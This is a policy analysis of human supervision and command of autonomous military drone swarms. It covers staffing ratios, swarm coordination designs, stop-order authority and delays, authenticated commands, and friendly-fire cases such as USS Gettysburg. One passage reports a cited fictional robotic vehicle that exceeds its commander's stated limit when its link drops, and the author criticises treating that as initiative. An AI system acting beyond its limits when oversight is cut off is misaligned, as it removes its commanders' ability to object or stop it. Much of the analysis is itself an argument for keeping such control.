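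The percentages do not determine how many machines one person may supervise. If we treat them crudely as a count, a force of 60 would have 12 crewed vehicles, 24 reusable drones and 24 expendable weapons. If all the expendable weapons were drones that needed supervision, each crew would have four machines, just within the slower ratio of five. But if an enemy destroyed six of the crewed vehicles, the surviving crews would have eight each. The enemy would have a strong reason to target crewed vehicles, since each one it destroyed would also leave four drones without a supervisor.

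The crew may be too busy to supervise the drones. A tank commander under fire is already looking for threats and directing the driver and gunner. A mixed team therefore needs a crew member whose main job is supervision, and a second vehicle whose crew can take over. During a handover, the drones should keep their weapons locked until someone in the second vehicle accepts responsibility for them.

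If faulty software forced the Army to ground its drones, Britain's mix would still leave it the crewed fifth of its force, along with shells and missiles that don't depend on that software. How well this would protect the Army depends on whether it keeps enough crewed vehicles to hold out alone or cuts them to pay for drones.

### Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces

Ukraine has had a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, since 2024. It has 2.5 per cent of the armed forces' personnel but accounts for 35 per cent of the enemy targets they hit, according to *Сили безпілотних систем*, an article from Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service.

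The comparison somewhat overstates the drone units' advantage, because much of the rest of the army is holding ground, moving supplies or treating the wounded. A count of hits also omits strikes on the wrong target. Still, the figures are good evidence that specialists can achieve far more with drones than their numbers would suggest. They can share technicians, workshops and lessons in ways that scattered operators cannot.

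In most of this work, a person is still at the controls. 24 Канал's *Автономність без контролю* ("Autonomy without control", 2026) reports that people make the decisions and directly control the aircraft. In the same report, Robert Brovdi, who commands the drone forces, warned that humanity is gradually losing control of AI in combat and called autonomous drones a plague of the third millennium. Brovdi does not oppose drones, and Revishvili's *Robert Brovdi, Commander of Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces, on Ukrainian Strategy* (2026) reports that they remain a priority at the tactical level.

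A force that flies its drones by hand has plenty of supervisors because the drones cannot fly without them, but software removes that guarantee. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), quotes an admirer of Ukraine's newer targeting software, who says it can pick out a target a kilometre away that the operator may not see. An operator who approves a box around an object too distant to recognise provides little supervision. Brovdi's warning shows that the commander understands the danger, but it includes no ratio of people to drones and no rule for when an operator should refuse.

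Ukraine also has little backup. Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that Ukraine increasingly relies on machines to hold its front line because it has too few soldiers. A country that short of soldiers may have no better choice, but grounding its drones could leave parts of the line almost undefended.

### Bolen's swarm maneuver groups

Bolen, a US Army major, would go much further than Ukraine. Each regiment in the proposed "swarm maneuver group" would have 1,012 aerial drones, or 728 aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles for coastal operations. A division would have three regiments and a corps three divisions, so an inland corps would have more than 9,000 drones. They would raid headquarters and supply depots deep in enemy territory, overwhelm air defences and protect landing forces.

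Under the plan, each regiment would include remotely piloted aircraft to provide "human-in-the-loop" command, but drones could choose and attack targets without an operator in designated strike zones. They could also take off without human approval if sensors detected signs of an enemy first strike. When the enemy jammed them, they would follow their algorithms or dive at a target.

Bolen recognises some of the risks. The strike zones would need approval at national level, and drones would need better ways to identify friendly forces, especially near civilians. Neither safeguard solves the problem of jamming. An enemy with a transmitter could cut off a regiment's supervisors and cause an attack at a time and place that no American commander had chosen.

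The proposal gives no number of supervisors. At the coastal force's ratio of 21 people for 48 drones, supervising an inland regiment around the clock would take about 440 people, or about 700 at the slower ratio. If supervisors only had to direct whole groups, with 40 drones each, perhaps 90 people would be enough for the regiment, but that would not be enough for a raid in which hundreds of drones found their own targets along the way.

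Bolen expects these groups to open the way for mainly crewed forces, which gives the wider plan some backup. But airborne troops or ships that rely on a drone screen might not be able to advance without it.

### The US Autonomous Warfare Command

Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026. It is to have "service-like authorities", which are powers of the kind that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it. A memo from the team's leaders, dated 30 November and obtained by Vincent, set these deadlines on the way to initial capability in October 2027:

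- 4 December 2026: issue guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics
- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers
- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander

The command could still end up with any of the three structures. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up a component command. Those components could train supervisors and lend them to ordinary units, or become drone formations that fight separately. Lending supervisors would be safer for most armed missions, because a specialist sitting beside a local commander can ask that commander who is in the next village.

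The mission statement that Vincent quotes emphasises "persistent combat power" and "winning the cost exchange" but does not mention supervision. None of the deadlines is for deciding how many drones one person may supervise. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the command's planners will judge success by how fast a fielded, scalable solution reaches troops who have a problem. The planners added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but by their measure a unit with new drones and nobody trained to supervise them would still count as a success.

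Critics expect the command to weaken oversight, and *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) quotes one, Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, who believes that avoiding oversight is the command's purpose. Murphy opposes the plan, and few of its details are public. Oversight of purchasing is also different from supervision of a weapon in flight, though Hegseth's suggestion to test weapons on the battlefield whenever feasible involves both. People need to watch unfamiliar software more closely, so units testing it this way should have more supervisors per drone than usual.

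Turse reports that the command will have its own manpower, budget and career paths, so it will at least have the means to staff itself properly. Its leaders could set a maximum ratio of drones to supervisors for each type of mission and refuse to declare initial capability until they have enough trained people for the drones they field. It would be better to do this in peacetime. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, finds that American drone autonomy still requires significant involvement from pilots, and warns that a major war might leave no time to redesign force structures and training.

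Standardised equipment would help too. In July 2026 the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put much of the military's uncrewed equipment and its swarming software under one manager, who also coordinates interface design and communications standards. A supervisor trained on a standard interface could take over another unit's drones in an emergency. But if every unit also runs the same software, a single fault could affect all of them, so the manager should standardise the interfaces more strictly than the programs that recognise targets.

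### Training, careers and manual skills

The Pentagon is introducing occupational specialties in each service for what Hegseth calls "autonomous warfighters". A separate career would let people practise supervision for years instead of learning it in one posting and moving on. But a specialist could know the console well and still not recognise what it shows. Someone who supervises drones over a harbour should have spent time in boats, and someone who supports infantry should have served alongside them.

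Promotion matters as much as training. When a supervisor halts a legitimate attack, the unit can see that it lost a target, but a supervisor who lets a mistaken attack go ahead may never hear about it, especially if nobody visits the site. Over a career, supervisors learn from this not to stop attacks. Steckler wants feedback systems that reward candour, and units could apply the same idea to stop orders by reviewing attacks that went ahead as carefully as those that somebody stopped.

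Skills fade when people stop using them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and that AI tools erode it by encouraging commanders to defer to them. Their argument draws on the nineteenth-century military theorist Carl von Clausewitz and concerns commanders, so it is only indirect evidence about drone operators. But supervisors who always accept a machine's assessment probably won't stay good at making their own.

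Practice need not take much time. If each of the coastal force's 21 supervisors flew a drone by hand for an hour a week, that would use less than 2 per cent of their combined 1,176 weekly hours of duty. They could spend another hour identifying vessels in raw video, without the software's labels. Commanders should sometimes plan a whole mission without the software.

### Keeping a crewed force in reserve

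A force may have to ground its autonomous systems because of a software fault, a suspected intrusion, a mistaken attack or bad weather. Bolen recounts that thick fog grounded drones for two days during the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia. A commander with no alternative to a faulty weapon will be under great pressure to keep using it, so having crewed forces in reserve makes it easier to give a stop order.

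Crewed forces need to take over only those drone tasks that cannot wait. The coastal force could suspend its search of distant waters for two days, but it could not leave the beach undefended. Its planners should list the urgent tasks and make sure that crews can perform them without the grounded software. The air-defence battery covers one of them. To stop a landing craft, the force might also need a few missiles that soldiers aim themselves.

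Supervisors who still practice flying drones by hand can provide part of this reserve. If only the target-recognition software is faulty, the seven people on duty could each fly one drone, and a shift of 11 could fly 11. This requires drones with a manual mode and working radio links, and it is useless in fog. A commander can test the whole arrangement by grounding the drones without warning for two days of an exercise.

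### Does the staffing cancel the savings?

Supervisors cost far more than small drones. Suppose each supervisor costs $150,000 a year and each drone $2,000. The coastal force's 48 drones would cost $96,000, while its 21 supervisors would cost $3.15 million every year, and 33 would cost almost $5 million. A force that bought drones to save on personnel might therefore save little.

Supervision still takes far fewer people than flying the drones by hand. One pilot per drone on three shifts would take 144 people, not counting reserves. Using 21 supervisors instead would cut that number by 85 per cent, and using 33 would cut it by 77 per cent. Supervised drones also keep the other benefits of autonomy, such as keeping soldiers out of range and flying through jamming.

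The number of supervisors needed also depends on how many drones are in the air, rather than how many the force owns. If the enemy shoots down 48 drones in a day and the force launches 48 replacements, the same 21 people can supervise them. Replacement drones therefore require far fewer additional supervisors than a larger swarm does, and a planner who wants the advantages of mass production should usually buy them first.

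The objection is strongest for attacks in crowded places. If each person can supervise only two drones, operating all 48 among fishing boats would take 24 supervisors and a reserve on every shift, or 75 people in all. That is more people than drones, and about half the number needed to fly them by hand. Autonomy saves much less labour there, and estimates of larger savings probably exclude the supervisors needed to notice the fishing boats.

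## How must command and control change for swarms?

A force with enough supervisors could still lose control of a group of drones if two supervisors sent it conflicting orders, or if each believed that only the other could stop it. Soldiers who receive conflicting orders can ask which one to follow, but for drones somebody has to decide this before launch. The right choice depends partly on how orders travel inside the swarm.

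### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four ways to divide work among the members of a swarm. They would have quite different effects on eight of the invented coastal force's drones searching a bay.

Under central control, every drone reports to one planner, a computer that assigns its task. The supervisor can redirect all eight drones by contacting only the planner, and can inspect its plan before they carry it out, so their behaviour is relatively predictable. But losing the planner can cripple the whole group, and an enemy who takes it over gains control of all eight drones. UNIDIR's *Swarm Robotics* (2020), from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a partial remedy for planners carried on a drone. If the enemy destroys the lead drone, another takes over by a fixed rule, such as the lowest tail number or the highest altitude.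 The supervisor has to know about the change, or a stop order addressed to the old leader will not reach the remaining drones.

Hierarchical control adds squad leaders. The eight drones might form two squads of four, each with a lead drone that passes on instructions, and the supervisor could redirect one squad or both. Losing a squad leader disrupts four drones and leaves the other four working, but orders take longer to arrive because each layer has to receive them and pass them on. UNIDIR reports that the method works particularly well in small groups. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) considers both of these centralised types easier to plan in advance than swarms without a leader.

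When the drones coordinate by consensus, they divide the work by voting or by auction. In an auction, each drone calculates a bid for each stretch of water, perhaps from its distance and remaining battery, and the best bid wins. Losing one drone matters little because the others can bid again. A faulty drone could do more harm. If its navigation wrongly placed it beside every target, it would win every auction. A supervisor can change the bidding rules or remove a target from the auction. The supervisor can predict that the drones will cover the bay, but not which drone will go where. Verbruggen reports that people find it hard to see how close such a swarm is to agreement.

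In emergent coordination, each drone reacts to the neighbours it observes, as starlings do in a flock, without a central planner or voting. The drones exchange no messages that an enemy could jam, and Scharre points out that an enemy cannot hijack the whole swarm through a central controller. But the supervisor has no central controller to send orders to either. People can set each drone's rules before launch, or steer the swarm indirectly with virtual markers that attract or repel drones. Verbruggen cites researchers who think it might be difficult even to abort a mission when such a swarm behaves dangerously. Testing also reveals less than usual, because proving that each drone meets its specification does not establish how eight drones will behave together.

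Air University's *Designing for Doctrine* gives a more optimistic account of predictability. It cites a model by Craig Reynolds in which simulated birds flock by following three rules: avoid collisions, match neighbours' velocity and stay close to them. Designers who control those rules can control the flock. This is convincing for movement, so emergent coordination is a reasonable way to keep drones apart. It is a poor way to choose targets, because none of the rules helps a drone tell a fishing boat from a landing craft.

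Forces will still be under pressure to decentralise. War on the Rocks compares a "Red" side, whose drones reorganise themselves while jammed, with a "Blue" side that relies on one operator for many drones or on drones that follow a leader. Blue adapts more slowly when the situation changes, and its central control is a single point of failure. The comparison is a fair criticism of how Blue fights, but it does not explain how anyone would stop Red's drones.

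UNIDIR compared designs on resilience, predictability, speed, sophistication and how much a person can influence them, and found that none was best on every measure. A force can use different methods for different decisions, as Scharre suggests. The coastal group could use flocking rules to avoid collisions and auctions to divide up the bay, while attacking only with its supervisor's permission.

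A stop order should bypass all of this. The supervisor should broadcast it directly to every drone, and each drone should then lock its own weapon. Verbruggen explains that repeatedly ordering a half-scattered swarm to regroup can scatter it further, so an operator sometimes does better to wait. The supervisor does not have to wait to send a stop order, because each drone can lock its weapon without coordinating with its neighbours.

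### What people add to an order

Mission command works because people fill the gaps in their orders. Scharre cites the Allied airdrop over Normandy in 1944, which scattered paratroopers so widely that it wrecked the detailed plans. The Germans still found the small groups almost impossible to counter. Scharre suggests that guidance as simple as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you" can convey a commander's intent. Devitt describes the opposite case, the Falklands War battle of Goose Green, where a detailed phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster.

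The Normandy guidance also shows why the method does not transfer directly to drones. French farmers, medics and children are not dressed like paratroopers, but a paratrooper knows without being told that the order does not apply to them. A drone programmed with the same sentence would be following its specification correctly if it treated all three as targets.

Human subordinates can also question an order. Suppose the commander of the coastal force orders attacks on any vessel with a bow ramp that approaches the beach. A lieutenant who knows the area would ask about the car ferry due at ten. Programmers can make a drone report certain conflicts, such as a target outside its permitted area, but they have to anticipate each kind, so the drone probably wouldn't report a problem with the ferry unless they had already thought of it.

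In a 2020 paper published by the Association of the U.S. Army (AUSA), the security specialist Robert Bunker observed that mission command was written for people because no military theorist had imagined armed robots. He wrote that machines have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". Of six common principles of mission command, he thought machines could meet the acceptance of risk but not mutual trust. He thought the other four, including shared understanding and disciplined initiative, applied only in part.

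Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) are more confident. They agree that a machine cannot trust its commander, but they upgrade the four doubtful principles to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. Their main support is a fictional story about a robotic vehicle that does what its commander wants. They acknowledge that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". Without a measure, a commander can test only whether a drone behaved correctly in the situations testers tried, not whether it understood an order.

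Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. Soldiers start to think of it as a loyal dog, but it follows the sergeant because a software quirk gives extra weight to a familiar beacon. The mistake is harmless there, but a supervisor who similarly believed that armed drones understood the mission might watch them less closely.

### Should "command" replace "control"?

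Since 2013, much of the debate about autonomous weapons has concerned "meaningful human control", a phrase coined by Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament group. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Moyes applied the phrase to individual attacks, and his concept included adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator and accountability for the people involved. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits Article 36 with making the case for a legal requirement of such control central to the debate.

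Hepworth and colleagues would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", a term Devitt introduced in 2023. A commander would state the intent and limits, and the machine would determine how to achieve that intent within those limits. Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant supervision gives an enemy more communications to attack and removes the speed that makes autonomy useful. They also point out that armed forces already assign responsibility through command.

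Their fictional vehicle shows both the appeal and the danger of this idea. It is carrying an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander has chosen a partly concealed route and told the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision when communications return.

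That was probably right for an ambulance, since waiting by the tree could have killed the patient. But the vehicle exceeded its stated limit when nobody could object, and Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success for disciplined initiative. An armed drone that did the same could attack a boat outside its permitted area, and approval afterwards would not help the crew. The rule that losing a link adds no permissions should hold even when the intent is clearly stated.

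Campaigners have further reasons to keep the word "control". The International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* argues that requiring such control would protect human dignity, help forces comply with the law and make it easier to hold people accountable. It calls for a treaty banning weapons that lack meaningful human control. Replacing "control" with "command" could let a government keep the accountability but drop the requirement that someone be able to intervene.

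The two sides may disagree less than their terms suggest. Longo places meaningful control of a swarm in design, training, deployment and review, with intervention "where feasible", rather than in a single operator's interventions. That already allows most of what Hepworth and colleagues want. Major Matthew Miller takes a middle position, defining meaningful human control through command responsibility, the legal doctrine under which commanders can be held responsible for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented. The doctrine would need some adaptation because a drone cannot commit a crime.

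Annett and Giordano, of the US National Defense University, wrote in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) that AI could not yet interpret intent accurately. They wanted immediate human approval for choosing and attacking targets, and accepted the delay this would cause. In May 2026 they shifted their emphasis. They argued in *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by Breaking Defense, that final approval comes too late because software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. They would instead build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights.

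Earlier choices can leave the person who approves a strike with few real options, but constraints and weights limit a drone in very different ways. Suppose a drone's software gives 10 points for hitting a landing craft and deducts 6 for leaving the permitted area. Leaving the area to hit a landing craft then scores 4, so the drone will do it. A large enough reward can outweigh any penalty, and engagement limits should not be open to that tradeoff. Weights are suitable for choices such as speed against battery life, while limits on force need to be constraints that a separate monitor enforces.

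It helps to define command as the duty to set a mission and answer for it, and control as the ability to change or stop it. A swarm needs both. Verbruggen asks whether it is fair to hold operators responsible for a weapon they are struggling to control, and an officer with command but no control would be in a worse position.

### Orders that a drone can check

An order for a swarm needs to state its purpose, so that people can tell when the mission no longer makes sense, and set limits that the drones' software can check. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones released from aircraft, it asked for a flight plan for each drone. UNIDIR recounts that planners had to move from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box" because the drones worked out their own paths in the air.

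An order for one group in the coastal force could fit on half a page:

| Item | Order |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep landing craft off the north beach until the villagers have left |
| Group | Group 3, eight drones |
| Supervisor | Lieutenant Marsh; Sergeant Okoro takes over if needed |
| Area | Box N4, 3 km by 2 km, at least 1 km from the fishing harbour |
| Time | 05:10 to 05:40 |
| Targets | Only landing craft that the supervisor has marked |
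| Attacks | No more than four, at least 60 seconds apart |
| Ask again | If another vessel comes within 300 metres of the target |
| Stop order | Lock all weapons, climb to 200 metres and wait |
| Lost link | Lock weapons two minutes after the last renewal; return by route 3 |

The purpose line is for Marsh. If the landing craft turn back at 05:25, the limits will still permit an attack, but Marsh can see there is no longer a reason for one. Most of the other lines contain a number or a code that the drones can check. The drones do not have to decide what counts as a landing craft, because Marsh marks each one.

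Before launch, the software should show Marsh its stored limits, with the box drawn on a map. Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle similarly repeats its mission back to the commander. This check matters most when officers give orders in ordinary speech, because a program could turn "the north beach" into the wrong box and still repeat the words correctly. Marsh should therefore check the map and the numbers as well as the wording.

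Devitt expects orders for machines to be much more detailed than orders for people, with many options worked out in advance. This is sensible for hazards that planners can foresee, but Devitt also points to extensive medical evidence that advance care directives do not improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways that nobody had discussed. An order that covers 30 minutes and that officers can rewrite is therefore usually safer than a 40-page order meant to last all week.

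### Who may launch, retask and stop

The order also needs a table of authority that applies to every group. In this one, the duty officer runs the shift of supervisors, and the battery commander leads the crewed air-defence battery:

| Person | Launch armed drones | Retask | Widen limits | Stop | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group supervisor | No | Own group, within its limits | No | Own group | Own short hold only |
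| Duty officer | With a second officer | Through the supervisor | No | All groups | With a second officer |
| Force commander | With a second officer | Through the supervisor | With a second officer | All groups | With a second officer |
| Battery commander | No | No | No | Groups near the battery | No |

One person can stop a group of drones, but restarting it generally takes two. The battery commander can stop nearby groups because the battery may be the first to learn that a ship has surrendered or that a friendly helicopter is approaching. That officer has no other power over the drones, so a mistake would prevent some attacks but could not cause one.

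Supervisors may hesitate to give a stop order that takes two officers to undo. They should therefore also have a short hold that locks the weapons at once and that they can lift themselves within one minute. If they don't lift it in that time, it becomes a full stop order. The hold lets a supervisor who sees something odd pause the attack before investigating.

Each group needs one named supervisor even when several people work with it. Scharre suggests that one person could monitor the vehicles' condition, another could set goals and a third could approve the use of force. This divides a heavy workload well, but if all three could retask the group, it might receive a new search area while it was still moving to the last one. New tasks should go through the named supervisor, though any of the three should be able to trigger a hold.

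At the end of a shift, Marsh tells Okoro where the drones are, which targets are marked, how many attacks remain and what seems unusual. Okoro repeats the limits and accepts the group on screen, and the software records the time. Marsh remains the supervisor until then. If Marsh collapses before handing over, the weapons lock until Okoro accepts.

The force also needs a rule for what happens if it loses its headquarters, since the duty officer and the force commander may both be there. The order should list their successors, starting with a deputy at another site. That deputy should be able to stop or recall every group immediately, but should be able to launch armed drones or widen limits only after finding a second officer and learning what each group is doing. Otherwise, an enemy could destroy the headquarters, capture the deputy's station and gain the force's most dangerous powers.

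Drones can automatically replace a lost leader by tail number, but a person who takes over must know that they are now responsible. The deputy should therefore announce the change and get a reply from each supervisor. Even then, if a radio breaks, the deputy and the headquarters might both believe they are in charge. In that case, a stop order from either should work, but supervisors should take other instructions only from whichever is higher on the succession list.

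### Eight attacks before the swarm stops

Even a valid stop order takes time to work. The number of attacks in the meantime is roughly the delay divided by the time between attacks. If a swarm attacks every 5 seconds, and people and machines together need 40 seconds to decide on, send and obey the order, the swarm will launch 40/5 = 8 attacks. If each munition takes 10 seconds to reach its target, two more were already in the air when the supervisor began to decide, so ten will land. This count starts when the supervisor notices the problem. If noticing it takes a minute, the swarm will launch 12 more attacks.

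A swarm can release munitions much faster than its average rate suggests. Suppose eight drones each release one munition in the same second, then do nothing for 40 seconds. The pause lowers the average rate, but all eight munitions will have been released long before any stop order arrives.

Suppose the 40 seconds consist of 20 to decide, 5 to send the order, 10 for lead drones to pass it on and 5 for each drone to lock its weapon. Broadcasting directly to every drone removes the 10-second relay, which cuts the delay to 30 seconds and the number of attacks to six. If a short hold also reduces the decision time to 5 seconds, the delay falls to 15 seconds and the attacks to three. Engineers could shorten the delay a little further, but a person will always need some time to understand what is happening.

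Slowing the attacks has a larger effect. At one attack every 20 seconds, two can begin during the original 40-second delay. Marsh's order requires 60 seconds between attacks, so no more than one can begin while a stop order takes effect. It also caps the total at four, which limits the damage if the stop order never arrives.

Slowing a swarm's attacks can let more landing craft reach the shore. If 12 craft cross the last stretch of water in one minute, a swarm that attacks every 5 seconds can attack all 12, while one that attacks every 20 seconds can attack only three. The commander might reasonably choose the faster rate against a landing on an evacuated beach, but near a fishing harbour the slower rate gives Marsh time to see what the last munition hit.

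The delay also matters when choosing a method of coordination. Verbruggen warns that swarms have longer delays than other systems and may take some time to carry out an operator's instructions, so they may not suit tasks that need constant control or urgent decisions. Many military tasks need one or the other. A commander should measure in exercises how long a whole group takes to stop, from the supervisor's first suspicion to the last weapon locking, and base the permitted rate of attack on the slowest results.

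### Generals who want to steer

A network that lets a senior officer stop any group can also show that officer the video from any drone. Senior officers will be strongly tempted to intervene, especially when the attack matters politically. But a general who looks at one screen for 30 seconds doesn't know what the supervisor has seen over the past hour. Scharre warns that controllers need training to recognise when an intervention will make the result worse, and a visiting general is unlikely to have had that training.

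The table of authority reduces this risk by sending senior officers' instructions through the supervisor. The force commander can still change the mission, but Marsh chooses when to pass the change to the drones and can point out a problem first. Devitt thinks senior leaders need only a summary of a system's limits and main decision points, while the officer who signs its orders needs to know the system intimately. A senior officer can use a summary to decide whether the mission should continue, but would need to know more to steer a drone.

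Senior officers sometimes know things a supervisor cannot, such as that a ceasefire began two minutes ago, and they can then issue a stop order. If they often bypass supervisors for any other reason, the supervisors will learn to wait for instructions, and the force will lose the speed expected from autonomy.

Giving too many people the power to stop a force can also paralyse it. Suppose each person independently has a 1 per cent chance per day of stopping a group by mistake. The chance of at least one mistaken stop is about 4 per cent a day with four people and almost 40 per cent with fifty. The force should therefore give the power only to people with a distinct reason to use it, and limit how many groups each can stop. A few mistaken stops are acceptable in a search, but they are much more serious when the drones are the only defence against a landing.

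### Forged orders and honest records

An enemy who could forge a stop order could disarm the force without fighting it. Drones should therefore obey only commands that carry a valid code, calculated from the command and a secret key. Like renewals, each command also needs a serial number and an expiry time, so that an enemy cannot replay it. With a 64-bit code, a random guess has about a one in 18 quintillion chance of working, so the enemy would do better to steal a key.

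The damage from a stolen key depends on what the key permits. Marsh's key should only be able to stop and retask Group 3, and launching armed drones or widening limits should require separate keys. Some of these can be physical. According to Verbruggen, a person must insert a key before an Aegis warship can fire a missile. If the enemy steals Marsh's key, the force loses the use of eight drones until someone cancels the key. If the enemy steals two officers' keys for widening limits, the drones could attack the wrong people, so those keys need much stronger protection.

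If drones obeyed any stop order, even one without a valid code, anyone with a suitable transmitter could disarm them, and commanders would soon switch the feature off. But if drones require a code, interference could garble a genuine order and they would ignore it. Sending the order several times reduces this risk. If each copy has an even chance of getting through, and the failures are independent, five copies give a 97 per cent chance that at least one arrives. Heavy jamming could block all five, but it would also block the renewals, so the weapons would lock within two minutes anyway.

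The code also protects a stop order that drones relay to one another. If each drone passes on the order with its original code, the next can check that it came from an authorised person. A captured drone could then block the order but could not forge one.

Annett and Giordano recommended in 2025 that such systems keep a continuous archive of what the machine did, the sequence of decisions and what its operators entered. For a swarm, the record should also include each handover, what the supervisor's screen showed and when each drone received each order. Drones should send short copies of this record to the control station during the mission, because investigators may be unable to recover the drone they most want to examine.

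Officers should review these records after ordinary missions as well as accidents. They could find that stop orders take 55 seconds instead of 40, or that a general has been directing drones through a nervous supervisor. The records can also protect supervisors. If Marsh ordered a stop at 05:21:10, six seconds after the drone released its munition, investigators should ask who set the rate of attack and what Marsh could have seen before the release.

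## How can autonomous forces work safely across domains?

In the invented coastal force, Lieutenant Marsh can halt Group 3's eight drones in well under a minute. But Marsh cannot stop the air-defence battery's crew from firing if they mistake the drones for an enemy attack, or stop the gunners inland who are about to shell the area the drones are crossing. Such accidents can happen even when each unit follows its own orders correctly, because of how the orders combine.

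### When separately controlled forces meet

The battery's crew watches for small objects flying in low from the sea. Both an enemy drone attack and Group 3 returning home fit that description.

Artillery is a less obvious danger. A shell is unlikely to hit a particular small drone in mid-air, but drones circling where shells burst are at risk. Even if gunners check that the sky over their target is empty before they fire, a drone can arrive before the shell does. If the shell takes 60 seconds to land, a drone flying at 25 metres a second can cover 1.5 kilometres in that time. Self-organising swarms add to the problem because drones that spread out to replace lost neighbours may cross into the gunners' area without anyone sending them there.

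Jamming can harm friendly forces before anyone fires. Suppose soldiers ashore switch on a jammer against enemy drones, and it also covers the frequencies on which the coastal force renews its own drones' permission to attack. Without renewal, all 48 drones lock their weapons two minutes later and fly home, towards a battery that isn't expecting them. A cyber unit could cause similar trouble by shutting down a phone network that both sides use.

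Military data networks share tracks, which are records of each detected object's position, course and presumed identity. If a radar operator mistakenly labels one of Marsh's drones hostile, the network may deliver that label to the battery, a warship and a fighter patrol within seconds. All three could then fire on it because of one person's error.

### How forces avoid one another now

The commander of a large operation normally gives one officer authority over its airspace. That officer's staff publish an order, often daily, that lists routes, heights and closed zones, and when each applies. On the ground, commanders draw boundaries between units, and a unit that wants to fire across one first asks the unit on the other side. Commanders also mark areas where nobody may fire without special permission.

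Electronic identification covers whatever the plans miss. Aircraft answer coded identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, and NATO forces share positions and tracks over the Link 16 radio network. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former fighter pilot said that pilots usually query the other aircraft's transponder and, if no friendly code comes back, fly close enough to identify it by sight. A missing reply is not a reason to attack an aircraft that has shown no hostile intent.

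These methods are harder to use with large groups of drones. Planners writing a daily order cannot predict where eight drones will go if the drones divide up their work in flight. If clearing a zone by voice takes five minutes, the drones can fly 7.5 kilometres before it is clear. Nobody can fly out to inspect 48 small drones one by one, and even up close they may be hard to tell apart, because the two sides may well use the same commercial model. Cheap drones often carry no IFF transponder, because it adds weight and cost, transmits a signal the enemy can locate, and may be captured when the drone crashes.

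### Forty-eight drones return at once

Suppose the battery correctly identifies each returning drone 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it mistakes at least one of the 48 for an enemy is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 0.38, or 38 per cent

Over ten such returns the chance rises to about 99 per cent. To cut the risk to 1 per cent per return, the battery would have to identify each drone correctly 99.98 per cent of the time. Errors are also often correlated. If the crew has failed to load the right code, the battery may fail to identify any of the 48 drones. The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down a Tornado in 2003 had failed to load one of its codes.

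A mistaken label need not lead to a shot if the crew checks what an "unknown" drone is before firing. Suppose two enemy drones fly in among the 48 friendly ones and always appear as unknown. On average, 0.48 friendly drones (48 × 0.01) will also appear as unknown, so roughly one unknown in five is friendly, and on a day with no enemy drones every unknown is friendly.

Crews cannot solve this by holding fire whenever they are unsure. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) relays an Army report's findings that radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded. Although the drone was undetected rather than misidentified, the attack shows that a single missed drone can kill several people, and why crews in Kuwait would have been nervous the next morning.

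### USS Gettysburg fires on its own jets

The best-documented recent failure involved crewed aircraft and a crewed ship. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The Navy published its investigation a year later, and Marine Corps Times (2025) describes it in detail.

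Link 16 and the IFF system had been failing for weeks, and the strike group had left the IFF faults largely unaddressed. On the night of the incident, Link 16 was down for about three hours. The Navy had struck Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded sooner than expected, so commanders switched more of the strike jets to air defence. The air defence plan had not reached every unit. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the ship's system had tagged the two returning jets as "unknown". According to the investigators, the crew wrongly believed that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

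The strike group's headquarters got its first sign of trouble when its lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had labelled an enemy cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer on watch gave no order to hold fire. The crew had fired both missiles within about a minute, so a faster order would probably not have saved the first jet. But they had also targeted a third jet, which was still in danger.

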